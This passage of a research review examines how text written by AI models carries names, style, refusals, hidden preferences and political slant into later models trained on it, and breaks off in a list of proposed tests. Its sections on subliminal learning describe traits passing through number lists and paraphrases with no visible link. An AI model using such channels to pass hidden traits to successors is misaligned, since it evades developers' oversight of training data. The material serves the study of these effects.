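Original web text still helped. With tutorials alone, the score was 12.3, but replacing half of them with web text raised it to 14.3. Most of the improvement came on tests of everyday language and common sense. Niklaus's team concluded that rephrased text lacks the linguistic variety of the web and can't replace it. That is plausible, but they inferred it from benchmark scores and did not measure how varied the trained models' writing is.

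In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) recommend a lower share of synthetic text. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted held-out text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. They studied only one round of training on synthetic text, so the results can't show whether losses build up over generations of models.

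These studies judged the trained models by benchmarks and prediction error. A model could improve on both and still be repetitive, for example by comparing time to a river whenever someone asks for a metaphor. Benchmark gains may also partly reflect format, since text that looks like exam questions may raise exam scores more than it improves a model in general. In an experiment described in *Gaperon*, researchers hid benchmark questions in a web corpus, and the filters that produced better models also ranked those questions higher.

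Niklaus and colleagues report that Nemotron-CC's developers rephrased two trillion tokens for the public dataset, equal to about a third of the number Olmo 3 used in its main pretraining stage. Cost is unlikely to stop developers from rephrasing text. Niklaus's team found that generators with about a billion parameters usually worked as well as much larger ones, and the team produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours.

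A model that rephrases a page has to keep its content, so a page that compares time to a thief is unlikely to end up comparing it to a river. Rephrasing therefore probably boosts the model's typical opinions and ideas less than writing from scratch does, though it could boost the model's typical wording and structure just as much. This is an inference from how rephrasing works, and none of these experiments tested it.

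### Base or tuned generators?

Developers usually generate synthetic text with post-trained models because these follow instructions. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *EPSVEC* how much this choice can reduce variety. They wanted synthetic datasets that protect the privacy of real ones, so they needed text as varied as the original. They asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for movie reviews and counted the different three-word openings.

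The tuned model opened its reviews in far fewer ways than the base model or human reviewers. Producing more text did not restore the variety, because the proportion of reviews with a new opening fell as it wrote more. Its reviews were also more one-sided than human reviews, which more often mixed praise and criticism. A classifier trained on real reviews could tell almost perfectly whether a tuned model's review was positive or negative.

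Even so, a language model acting as judge rated the tuned model's reviews above the real ones. A developer who filtered reviews by such ratings would tend to keep the more uniform text.

The experiment covered one model and one type of text, and the tuned model had no source page. Rephrasing should produce more varied text because every source page is different, but it doesn't always prevent repetition. When Niklaus and colleagues had models turn web pages into math problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3 began with "Problem:". Some repetition is natural in this format, but SmolLM2, another post-trained model of about the same size, produced 1,897 different openings.

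Models trained on SmolLM2's text also scored higher, averaging 16.6 across four formats against 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's, even though many of SmolLM2's math problems lacked a complete solution. Niklaus's team attributed the higher scores mainly to the text's greater variety, though SmolLM2's post-training had also included rewriting. If the team is right, developers have a reason to choose less repetitive generators, which would lower the boost.

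### Assistant answers in late pretraining

The most direct route is to put assistant-style data into the last stages of pretraining, as Olmo 3's developers did in midtraining. Kang and colleagues mention that Meta has also described a midtraining stage with synthetic reasoning data.

The amounts are small compared with the text from the web. Even if models had written all of Olmo 3's midtraining data, it would make up less than 2% of the tokens used in pretraining. But this text comes near the end of pretraining, in the same question-and-answer form that people will later use with the model, so it may affect the base model's answers more than its share of the tokens suggests.

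Midtraining also makes inherited narrowing harder to identify. If a new base model gives narrow answers, the cause could be assistant text from the web, rephrased pages, or a few billion tokens of answers that its developer added on purpose. Filtering AI text out of the web crawl would address only the first.

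## Do stock phrases, style and persona pass to later models through text?

When developers fine-tune language models on earlier assistants' answers, the models pick up those assistants' style, stock wording and even names. There is less evidence that models pick these up from web text during pretraining. Recent base models have clearly learned what well-known assistants sound like. But the stock words that have been traced best, a set of names and settings used in stories, seem to have reached a later model mainly through its post-training data.

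### Models that give another model's name

A wrong name is a useful sign of inheritance, because a developer has no reason to teach a model a competitor's name. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which 190 models answered short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a name other than their own at least once, and about 8% of all answers contained a wrong name. Most models rarely made this mistake, but some made it consistently. When Kimi K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. Olmo's Instruct models were similarly consistent in calling themselves ChatGPT.

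One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. This fits Olmo's Instruct models, since the disclosed fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 version includes answers from GPT models. Another explanation is that a model learns from web text which names AI assistants usually have. This better fits Claude Opus 4.8, which gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese. Text by and about Chinese assistants is presumably more common in that language.

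A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, doubted that distillation alone could explain such mistakes, because a developer could replace "Claude" with its own model's name in the training data. An experiment posted on LessWrong in July 2026 shows that replacing the name might not be enough.

The researchers put 1,000 everyday questions to six assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They dropped every question or answer that mentioned an AI model or company, then fine-tuned nine base models on what remained. As a control, they fine-tuned each base model on human-written answers. They then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

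The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers before any tuning, 45.5% after tuning on the human answers and 70.5% after tuning on GPT-4o's answers. It called itself Claude in 2.8% of its answers after tuning on the human answers, 52.8% after tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's and 54.0% after tuning on Claude Sonnet 5's. None of the tuning text contained either name.

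The rise from 25.6% to 45.5% can't come from GPT-4o's style, because people wrote the answers used for that tuning. Tuning on questions and answers probably made the base model act more like an assistant, and GPT was probably the assistant that appeared most often in its training data. GPT-4o's text therefore accounts for about 25 points of the 45-point rise in claims to be GPT.

### How a model can learn a name from text without names

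The researchers think that the base models had linked certain styles with certain names during pretraining. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers then made a model write like Claude, and a model that writes like Claude tends to say it is Claude. They counted 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning Olmo on DeepSeek-V3's answers had little effect on which name it gave.

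The models' mistakes support this explanation, because the models mostly named older, more famous members of the teacher's family instead of the teacher itself. The effect was also larger in base models with more recent training data. Pythia, a model family trained on a 2020 corpus, showed no significant effect. The other base models all called themselves GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. Claude's answers had a similar effect only on more recent models, and Gemini's only on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which were among the newest.

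The trend has other possible causes. Newer base models are often more capable, and larger models within a family tended to show a stronger effect. Some developers also add assistant answers late in pretraining. The two Qwen 3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen, which suggests that their developer had included text about the model's identity in the training data.

Even so, this is some of the best evidence that assistant text in pretraining data affects later models. A base model could learn the name "ChatGPT" from news articles, but it must have seen examples of a style to link it with that name.

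This kind of learning could also make dilution less effective. A base model is unlikely to sound like ChatGPT when it continues a cookery blog. But when a prompt looks like a conversation with an AI assistant, the most relevant training examples are transcripts of such conversations, in which models wrote nearly all the answers. The synthetic share of those examples could be close to 100%, even if it is only 10% across the web, so a base model could reproduce an assistant's habits there with little dilution. The experiment measured names, not the variety of the answers, so it didn't test this.

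### Does the style bring anything else with it?

To test whether the style or the content of Claude Sonnet 4's answers mattered, the researchers rewrote them in a crude "caveman" style, removed the formatting, and used the results to tune three already post-trained models. In two of them, nearly all of the effect disappeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the original answers had increased how often the model claimed to be Claude by 66 percentage points, and the rewritten answers still increased it by 28. Style was therefore the main cause in two models, but the third also responded to something in the content. The test can't separate wording from layout because the rewriting changed both.

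A model can start to call itself Claude without adopting Claude's views. After tuning on Claude's answers, a large Qwen 3.5 assistant called itself Claude in 40.3% of its answers, compared with 4.0% after tuning on human answers. When asked 20 questions on politically sensitive topics in China, five times each, the version tuned on Claude's answers still asserted the Chinese government's position far more often than Claude or GPT-4o, which almost never did. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China.

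This is only weak evidence that opinions don't pass through text, because the model trained on 1,000 answers to mundane questions, which gave it little chance to learn Claude's views on China.

The researchers ran each setup only once and didn't try other learning rates. With 176 answers per model, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the jump from 2.8% to more than 50% is too large to dismiss as noise. Results were less consistent for assistants than for base models. Some assistants, such as Nemotron, hardly changed, perhaps because their developers had trained them more firmly to give their own name.

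### Why do base models refuse requests?

Refusing harmful requests is another assistant habit that appears before post-training. The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* compares three small base models with their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of them on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

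Three explanations would make this a result of the newer models' training data:

- **Leaked assistant text.** Two of the models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, had trained on data from after ChatGPT's release, and many of their refusals sounded like a chat model's.
- **Deliberate additions.** The developers of Qwen 2 reported that they put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into pretraining. Commenters suspected that Qwen 1.5 had similar data.
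- **Filtering.** Gemma 2's developers removed unsafe text from the pretraining data. This may have left fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests, making refusal a more likely continuation.

The third model, LLaMA 1, refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its data came from before ChatGPT's release. A commenter found that Pythia refused 13% of them, and all of them when the prompt first described a polite and helpful assistant. People often write online that they can't help with something, and a base model can predict that a polite assistant would refuse a harmful request, so refusals alone are poor evidence that a model learned to refuse from an earlier model's text.

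The manner of refusal may be better evidence. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, or claimed not to understand, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. The post also examines a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, removing this direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, and the direction from the chat version also worked in the base model. Removing the direction didn't work in LLaMA 1. This fits the idea that newer base models had already learned to refuse as assistants do, but LLaMA 1 was also less capable, and three models are too few to separate the two causes.

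### Students don't simply copy their teachers

In research on inheritance through fine-tuning, the model that writes the training text is called the teacher and the model that learns from it is called the student. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, tested six teacher-student pairs of Llama 2 and Mixtral models, including some in which a model learned from its own output. The teachers answered about 52,000 ordinary prompts, and the students trained on the answers.

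Many of the students' traits changed, though not always towards the teacher's. Llama 2 and Mixtral each gave answers more than twice as long after training on the other's text. Copying alone can't explain this, since it should have shortened the answers of whichever model originally wrote more. Vocabulary diversity changed by up to 16%. A student's social bias score sometimes fell even though its teacher scored higher. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairs, possibly because fine-tuning weakened the students' earlier safety training.

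Students also picked up some of their teachers' preferences. After training on a teacher's text, a student agreed with that teacher up to 13.2% more often when judging pairs of answers, and it favored answers from the teacher's model family slightly more than before. A developer who uses such a student to rate or filter training data could therefore pass on the teacher's preferences a second time. The model the student started from still influenced its judgments more than the new data did.

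Selecting the training answers had a clearer effect. Shimabucoro's team had models write ten answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the most varied vocabulary. Training Mixtral on these answers raised its vocabulary diversity score from 55.5 to 79.4, while training it on randomly chosen answers raised the score to 67.7. A student model can learn a preference expressed only through the choice of which answers to keep, as in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyzed.

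### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student model can also pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it, an effect called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the same model on those lists. Even after they removed references to the trait, the student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

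Cloud's team attributed this to the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the owl-preferring teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs on some input respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change and Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. So, as long as the changes are small, imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument doesn't hold if the two models start from different weights.

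Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the teacher and student need a shared starting point. They used base models, so their results are more relevant to pretraining than tests on assistants are. Teachers that preferred a particular animal wrote lists of numbers for students to train on, while control students trained on lists from a model without that preference. The table shows how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than every comparable control student, and how much the preference typically rose in those runs.

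| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same Olmo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Olmo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

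Some of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang's team built new lists that matched these frequencies but ignored the order. These lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models and 5 to 36% in four Olmo models. A reader would see nothing about animals in such a list, but a slight excess of some numbers was enough to pass part of the effect to the student.

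The ability to pick up a preference from numbers also developed late in Pythia, staying weak for much of pretraining and then rising sharply. A new base model starts from random weights, so it might learn little from such signals in the text it sees early in training. This is an inference, because Tang's team fine-tuned copies of partly trained models on the number lists rather than mixing the lists into pretraining.

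### When the meaning stays the same

Gisler's team tested a case closer to rephrased pretraining data. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model threw out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the team removed any with words related to the animal. They then trained GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

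Training on paraphrases from a teacher with a favorite animal raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher without one. The effect was only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and for owls it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The team then had the teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose, by 18.1 points, and the same test with eagles gave a rise of 12.8 points. In a second check, fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases had softened or reversed the insults.

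Developers who use models to rephrase web pages can't assume, then, that a faithful paraphrase passes on nothing from the model that wrote it. But subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model, as they were here. The effect should be weaker when a developer rephrases pages with one model and pretrains another from scratch. The tests also covered only a preference for animals, and the team did not establish how the paraphrases transmitted it.

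When later models train on web text written by earlier ones, visible style probably matters more than hidden signals. Any language model can learn that one phrase often follows another, whatever weights it started from. Hidden signals depend much more on how similar the two models are, and the web mixes text from many different assistants. Filtering by content can miss hidden signals, but they probably matter most when a company trains a model on the output of its own closely related models.

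### Elara, Elias and the lighthouse

Researchers can use overused words to trace inheritance outside the laboratory. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared models' stories with human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The ratio is so high partly because people hardly ever use the name. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in 98.5% of the 67 models studied. The team also counted three-word patterns after removing common words such as "above". A voice "barely above a whisper" was among the 40 most overused of these patterns in 68.7% of the models.

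Similar post-training could explain many of these shared words, for example if every company's raters reward dramatic verbs. Research on "delve", a word that became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release, gives this explanation some support. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found no evidence that training data, model architecture or choice of algorithm caused such overuse. Its comparison of models was consistent with a role for RLHF, but its experiment with human participants was inconclusive.

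An invented or very rare name is better evidence. Raters may like soft, old-fashioned names, but shared taste alone is unlikely to lead several companies' models to the same one. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo. The prompts were as simple as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including Elias, Elara, "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half had a lighthouse.

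They then looked for the words in human fiction and in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Web fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

All three words were rare in the pretraining data, so Olmo 3 probably didn't learn to favor them from the web. They were more common in the post-training stories, but far less common there than in the stories the models wrote. 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

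Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training against adult content and copyrighted characters pushes models towards the few bland stories that remain. This would explain how a small set of examples could have such a large effect, but they haven't tested it.

The words may still have come from earlier models. "Elara" was almost absent from the novels but appeared 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction, and human authors are unlikely to have used the name that often. Some of the post-training collections include answers by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. If earlier models wrote the stories with Elara, the name passed to later models through post-training data rather than through text from the web.

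The web route could become more important. If a tenth of the fiction in a future corpus used "Elias" as often as these models did, and the rest used it as often as Olmo 3's web fiction, the name would appear about 246 times per million words, about 60 times as often as now. Post-training also appears to multiply the name's frequency far beyond the threshold at which a rare phrase can spread. But real users give more specific prompts than "Write a story", so published stories probably use the name less often.

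### Can a family tree show inheritance?

*PhyloLM* (2024) adapts methods from biology to group models by their output. It treats a context as a gene and the possible next tokens as its variants, then builds a tree from how similarly the models continue the same contexts. The method recovered known families of open models. Models in a family often share weights, data and developers, so this doesn't show that the method can detect inheritance through published text alone.

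Sam Paech, the lead author of *Antislop*, built similar trees from overused words. In *Using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025), an earlier version of DeepSeek's R1 sits near OpenAI's models and a new version sits near Google's Gemini. Paech infers that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini for its synthetic data. This is plausible, because the mix of text on the web changes gradually and would be unlikely to cause such a sudden move. But a tree can show only that two models write alike, not which influenced the other or whether both learned from a third source.

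Paech's team found that models from one family tend to overuse the same words, and that these words differ between families. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, which analyzed almost 45,000 stories by 20 models in four languages, found that the favored names depend on the model and the language. Each company's own data and post-training still seem to influence these choices more than shared web text does, because shared text should make models from different companies more alike than this.

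The same study found that when a prompt banned a model's usual names, the model began to overuse others. So a model's tendency to reuse a few names is partly separate from its preference for particular names. Inherited text might teach a model to choose Elara, while the model's own post-training might make it choose that name repeatedly. Removing every Elara from a corpus could then change which name the model overuses without making its stories more varied.

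### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a finished model on text from only one teacher, whereas pretraining corpora mix text from many assistants with much more human writing. Fine-tuning results are therefore a good guide to what happens when developers use assistant answers for SFT, and a fair guide to midtraining, where such answers come late and in concentrated form. They can't show how strong the effect would be in a diluted mixture.

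Pretraining and fine-tuning may also have different effects. Fine-tuning on a thousand answers without names couldn't have taught Olmo that Claude exists. It made Olmo use an association it had already learned in pretraining. The same fine-tuning failed with Pythia, which hadn't learned that association. A small fine-tuning effect can therefore mean either that the base model had never learned the trait or that the new examples failed to bring it out.

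The concentration of examples at one stage of training can matter more than their share of all the training data. The 3,053 stories with words such as "lighthouse" and "Elias" made up less than one in a million of the documents that Olmo 3 trained on, but nearly 4% of the stories in its post-training data. If the same stories had been scattered among billions of web pages, they would probably have had little effect.

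## Are narrowed opinions passed on as well?

Post-training can make an assistant take one side of a contested question almost every time, and opinions can drift when models train on earlier models' text. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately, so it is still unknown whether a later model inherits the views that post-training gave an earlier one.

### Average and spread

An opinion distribution is the share of answers that take each possible position on a question. Suppose a survey asks whether cities should ban cars from their centers, and 55% of people say yes and the rest say no. A model that reproduced this distribution would say yes in about 55 of 100 separate conversations, while a tuned assistant might say yes in 98. By the RLHF formula, a β of 0.05 is enough to cause this narrowing if the reference model and the raters are both split 55 to 45.

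The average view and the spread of views can change separately on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for), but not when there are only two possible answers.

| Answers | Average | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| People: half answer 2, half answer 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that answers 5 or 9 equally often | 7 | 2 |
| Model that always answers 7 | 7 | 0 |

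The model that always answers 4 would look unbiased in a study that compared averages, even though nobody in the survey gave that answer.

Many studies of bias compare averages. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) had six models answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey as if they were people of a given age, sex, class and education in Argentina, Britain, China or the United States. The models' averages differed significantly from the human average in 85 of 90 comparisons. In 60.8% of cases, the average of two randomly chosen people was closer to the population's average than the models' average was.

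Ivetta and colleagues cite Boelaert and colleagues (2024), who found that models' survey answers cluster more than people's do. The direction of the models' error also changed from topic to topic, so the models were not simply reproducing one social group's views.

### Before and after post-training

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early study comparing models' answers with public opinion surveys. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) lists it among the studies that found that post-trained models concentrate on particular opinions and values.

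News writing is closer to what ends up on the web than survey answers are. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, took 2,100 human-written articles on seven subjects, including politics, guns, religion and sport. They gave nine models the summary of each article and asked for a new article of about 250 words. They then used classifiers to estimate how likely each text was to be right-wing or left-wing, and subtracted the human article's score from the model's. This reduces the effect of a classifier's own slant, which affects both scores.

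The only models that shifted significantly were instruction-tuned, and they shifted left. GPT-4 moved furthest, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. The base models leaned slightly left but stayed nearer the center. One tuned model, Gemma Instruct, was also mostly neutral, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

Trhlik and Stenetorp also asked for left-wing and right-wing articles. Most of the tuned models followed these requests unevenly, usually writing a centrist article when asked for a right-wing one. The base models didn't respond consistently to either request. This makes their neutrality harder to interpret, since a model that ignores part of its prompt may also follow the summary less closely. The base models also received differently worded prompts, because they continue text instead of following instructions.

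The study measured each model's average lean, so it is good evidence of a shift, but it can't show whether any views disappeared. The diversity losses on PRISM and TruthfulQA can't show this either.

### Missing by default, available on request

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two ways post-training can narrow the perspectives a model expresses. In default collapse, the model's answers to neutral questions concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model also becomes worse at expressing another perspective when a user explicitly asks for it. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss.

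To study both, they used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as collectivism to individualism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of six scales, giving 12 training runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training to test whether the effects reached new topics.

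Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened even on new topics and when a model had originally leaned the other way. The models also became more likely to take the trained side when answering in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

Steerability lasted longer. At first the models could argue either side on request, but they gradually lost this ability as training continued or the KL penalty weakened. When steering failed on a multiple-choice question, the model chose the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for. Some versions could still argue the other side in their own words at this point, but further training weakened that too.

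The researchers then found that the models failed to give the other side's answer mostly because they could no longer recognize it, not because they were refusing. A little extra training on matching answers to perspectives raised both recognition and steerability in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its one-sided default. The lost view was therefore easy to recover, at least for someone able to retrain the model.

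These results come from deliberately one-sided training, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many aims. The multiple-choice test also counted the more probable option as the model's answer, so a model that would give the minority answer 40% of the time gets the same score as one that would never give it. The test is therefore better at showing which answer a model usually gives than how often it would give the other one.

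The difference between the two losses matters for the next corpus, because text that assistants could have written but didn't won't be in it. Most people probably ask for a blog post or an explanation without naming a perspective, so most published assistant text is probably default output, though none of these studies measured this. Suppose nine in ten users ask the car question neutrally and get a yes 98% of the time. The rest ask for an argument for their own side, and they split 55% yes to 45% no, like the public. The "no" side then makes up 6.3% of the assistant's text. If half of all users name their side, that share rises to 23.5%. If steering stops working, every user gets the default and the share falls to 2%.

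Human writing still dilutes the effect. If the assistant wrote a tenth of the next corpus's text on the subject, and 6.3% of what it wrote took the "no" side, that side's share of all the text on the subject would fall only from 45% to 41%. If the assistant wrote half, the share would fall to 26%.

### Twenty generations of tweets

The most detailed study of how opinions change when models train on model text is by Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They first fine-tuned a small base model on 8,000 human texts. They then added the texts it wrote, along with new human texts, to a growing pool. In each later generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model on 4,000 texts from the pool, choosing the model at random from four with between one and two billion parameters. They continued for 20 generations and repeated each chain five times.

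This design resembles the web more closely than a chain in which each model sees only its predecessor's output, because old text remains, people keep writing, and no model inherits another's weights. In a side experiment, up to 20 models wrote in each generation, and the synthetic share had the same overall effect.

On a collection of ordinary tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of each generation's new text. The losses grew at an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off from a half upwards. These results cover only quality and diversity on one dataset, so they don't show that a synthetic share of a sixteenth is too small to narrow opinions.

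Results differed on other datasets. One set of Reddit posts lost much of its quality and diversity, while another lost little. With Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest losses came when an intermediate share of the training text was synthetic. Kovač and colleagues suggest that a model learns more readily from text that already matches its tendencies, as text written by similar models does. At an intermediate share, the model would then largely ignore the human text and learn from a small amount of synthetic text. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation where the model favored even numbers and the human data contained only odd ones. If language models learn this way, synthetic text has more influence than its share of the corpus suggests, and the dilution in the car example would be weaker.

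The team also tested whether changes in one kind of text affect another. They trained models on mixtures of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, then asked for each kind separately. They looked for links between 18 properties of the human data, such as the quality of the tweets, and the losses in each kind of output. Of the 21 significant links, only three crossed from one kind of text to another. With 72 possible links of that sort and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or four.

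A slanted set of blog posts might therefore have little effect on how a model writes encyclopedia entries. But the experiment measured quality and diversity rather than opinions, and its prompts told the model which kind of text to write. Opinions may carry over between subjects more easily than styles do between websites, since the preferences that Dierking's team trained carried over to new topics.

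To study politics, Kovač's team used tweets that US senators posted in 2021. They made five datasets, with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the tweets from the left-wing half of the collection, and ran a chain on each. A language model rated the output from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

| Lean of the human tweets | Change after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| Strongly left or strongly right | Moved towards the center |
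| Moderately left | Moved further left |
| Moderately right | Crossed to the left |

Recycling therefore reduced, amplified or reversed the lean, depending on the human data. The largest changes occurred in the most one-sided datasets.

The spread of views also narrowed. Tweets with extreme views on either side became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderate left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. The models kept writing about politics, so they hadn't simply changed the subject. When the team left out the neutral tweets, the leftward drift was larger. The models seem to drift both towards neutral statements, which makes extreme views rarer, and towards the left, which moves the average.

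The method may explain some of this. The software dropped every token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one, which could remove unusual views in the same way as top-p sampling. The rater was also a post-trained model, Llama 3.3, and Trhlik and Stenetorp found that such models have political slants when they classify text. A slanted rater could put the center in the wrong place, so it is less certain that a lean was reversed than that it moved.

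### Can opinions narrow without model collapse?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification* that narrowing of opinions and model breakdown can happen separately. Developers would notice a breakdown, but they might miss narrowing that happened without one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US political news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They ran a chain to generation 10, using the same 64-token continuations as Shumailov and colleagues, and used a classifier to label the political lean of the output.

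Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right. This rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and to 67.6% by generation 6. About 35% were centrist throughout, so by then almost none leaned left. In one example, the original article referred to "undocumented" immigrants, and every later version used "illegal" instead.

Text quality also declined, and by generation 10 much of the output was incoherent. Wang and colleagues offer a simulation, two experiments with human text and an analysis of the network as evidence that the slant has a separate cause.

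In the simulation, they fitted a series of curves to large samples, so that chance losses hardly mattered. They gave more weight to data points that were likely under the previous curve. With this weighting, the curves became narrower and drifted towards the first curve's bias, but without it they stayed in place. If each model's output is weighted by that model's own probabilities, every round squares those probabilities, just as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would. The simulation shows that a preference for familiar data is enough to narrow a distribution. They assumed that language models have such a preference, which Kovač's team also proposed to explain the Wikipedia results.

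The experiments with human text are less convincing. When the team kept 10% of the real articles in every round, quality held up and the right-leaning share was 41.9% at generation 10, lower than at the start. Keeping all earlier data gave a similar result, so in the main experiment both remedies reduced the loss of quality as well as the right-leaning share.

The case for separate causes depends more on a variant in which every human article was centrist. With 10% human articles in each round, quality again held up, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang's team counts this as amplified bias, but it could equally mean that the models were gradually learning their data better, since a model that learned the human articles perfectly would produce only centrist ones.

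The team compared 66 versions of GPT-2 and found that, of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that varied with political lean and 1,033 had weights that varied with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, about as many as the 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. The changes in lean and quality therefore seem largely separate inside the network, though a correlation can't show that these neurons caused either.

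GPT-2 also generated its text without random sampling. As with Shumailov's beam search, this probably made the chains narrow faster than they would have with ordinary sampling.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a newer study with a better control, measures how much a person's gender affects a model's ability to identify their profession from a short biography. In the control models, which kept training on human text, this gap stayed between about 11 and 13, close to the original model's 10.3. In models that trained on synthetic text, it reached between 14 and 20, and it generally grew before scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly. The result supports the idea that a slant can grow while a model still appears to work well, although gender stereotypes aren't opinions on contested questions.

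A trait can also become stronger without an immediate loss of variety. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly applied DPO to a model that tended toward superstitious optimism, the range of likely continuations at first widened as the trait grew. The range shrank in the runs where the text became incoherent. A later model could therefore inherit a shift in the average answer even if its answers remained varied.

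### What would show that tuned opinions are inherited?

Kovač's and Wang's chains don't include preference tuning. Opinions can drift in these chains as models train on model text, but the drift starts from the tendencies of base models, not from views that raters or developers favored. Roe's team used DPO, but in a separate chain from its training on documents. The Qwen assistant trained on Claude's answers to everyday questions didn't adopt Claude's position on Taiwan.

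The directions of drift are weak evidence that narrowed opinions are passed on. GPT-2, which OpenAI released years before ChatGPT, drifted to the political right. The newer base models in Kovač's chains drifted towards neutral and left-leaning text, similar to the lean that Trhlik and Stenetorp found in tuned assistants. The newer models may have picked up this lean from assistants' text in their pretraining data. But the two studies of drift used different kinds of text and measured political lean differently, and the human writing in the newer corpora could also have caused the lean.

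A direct test would need opposing views and models trained from scratch:

1. Preference-tune two copies of a base model towards opposite sides of the same questions.
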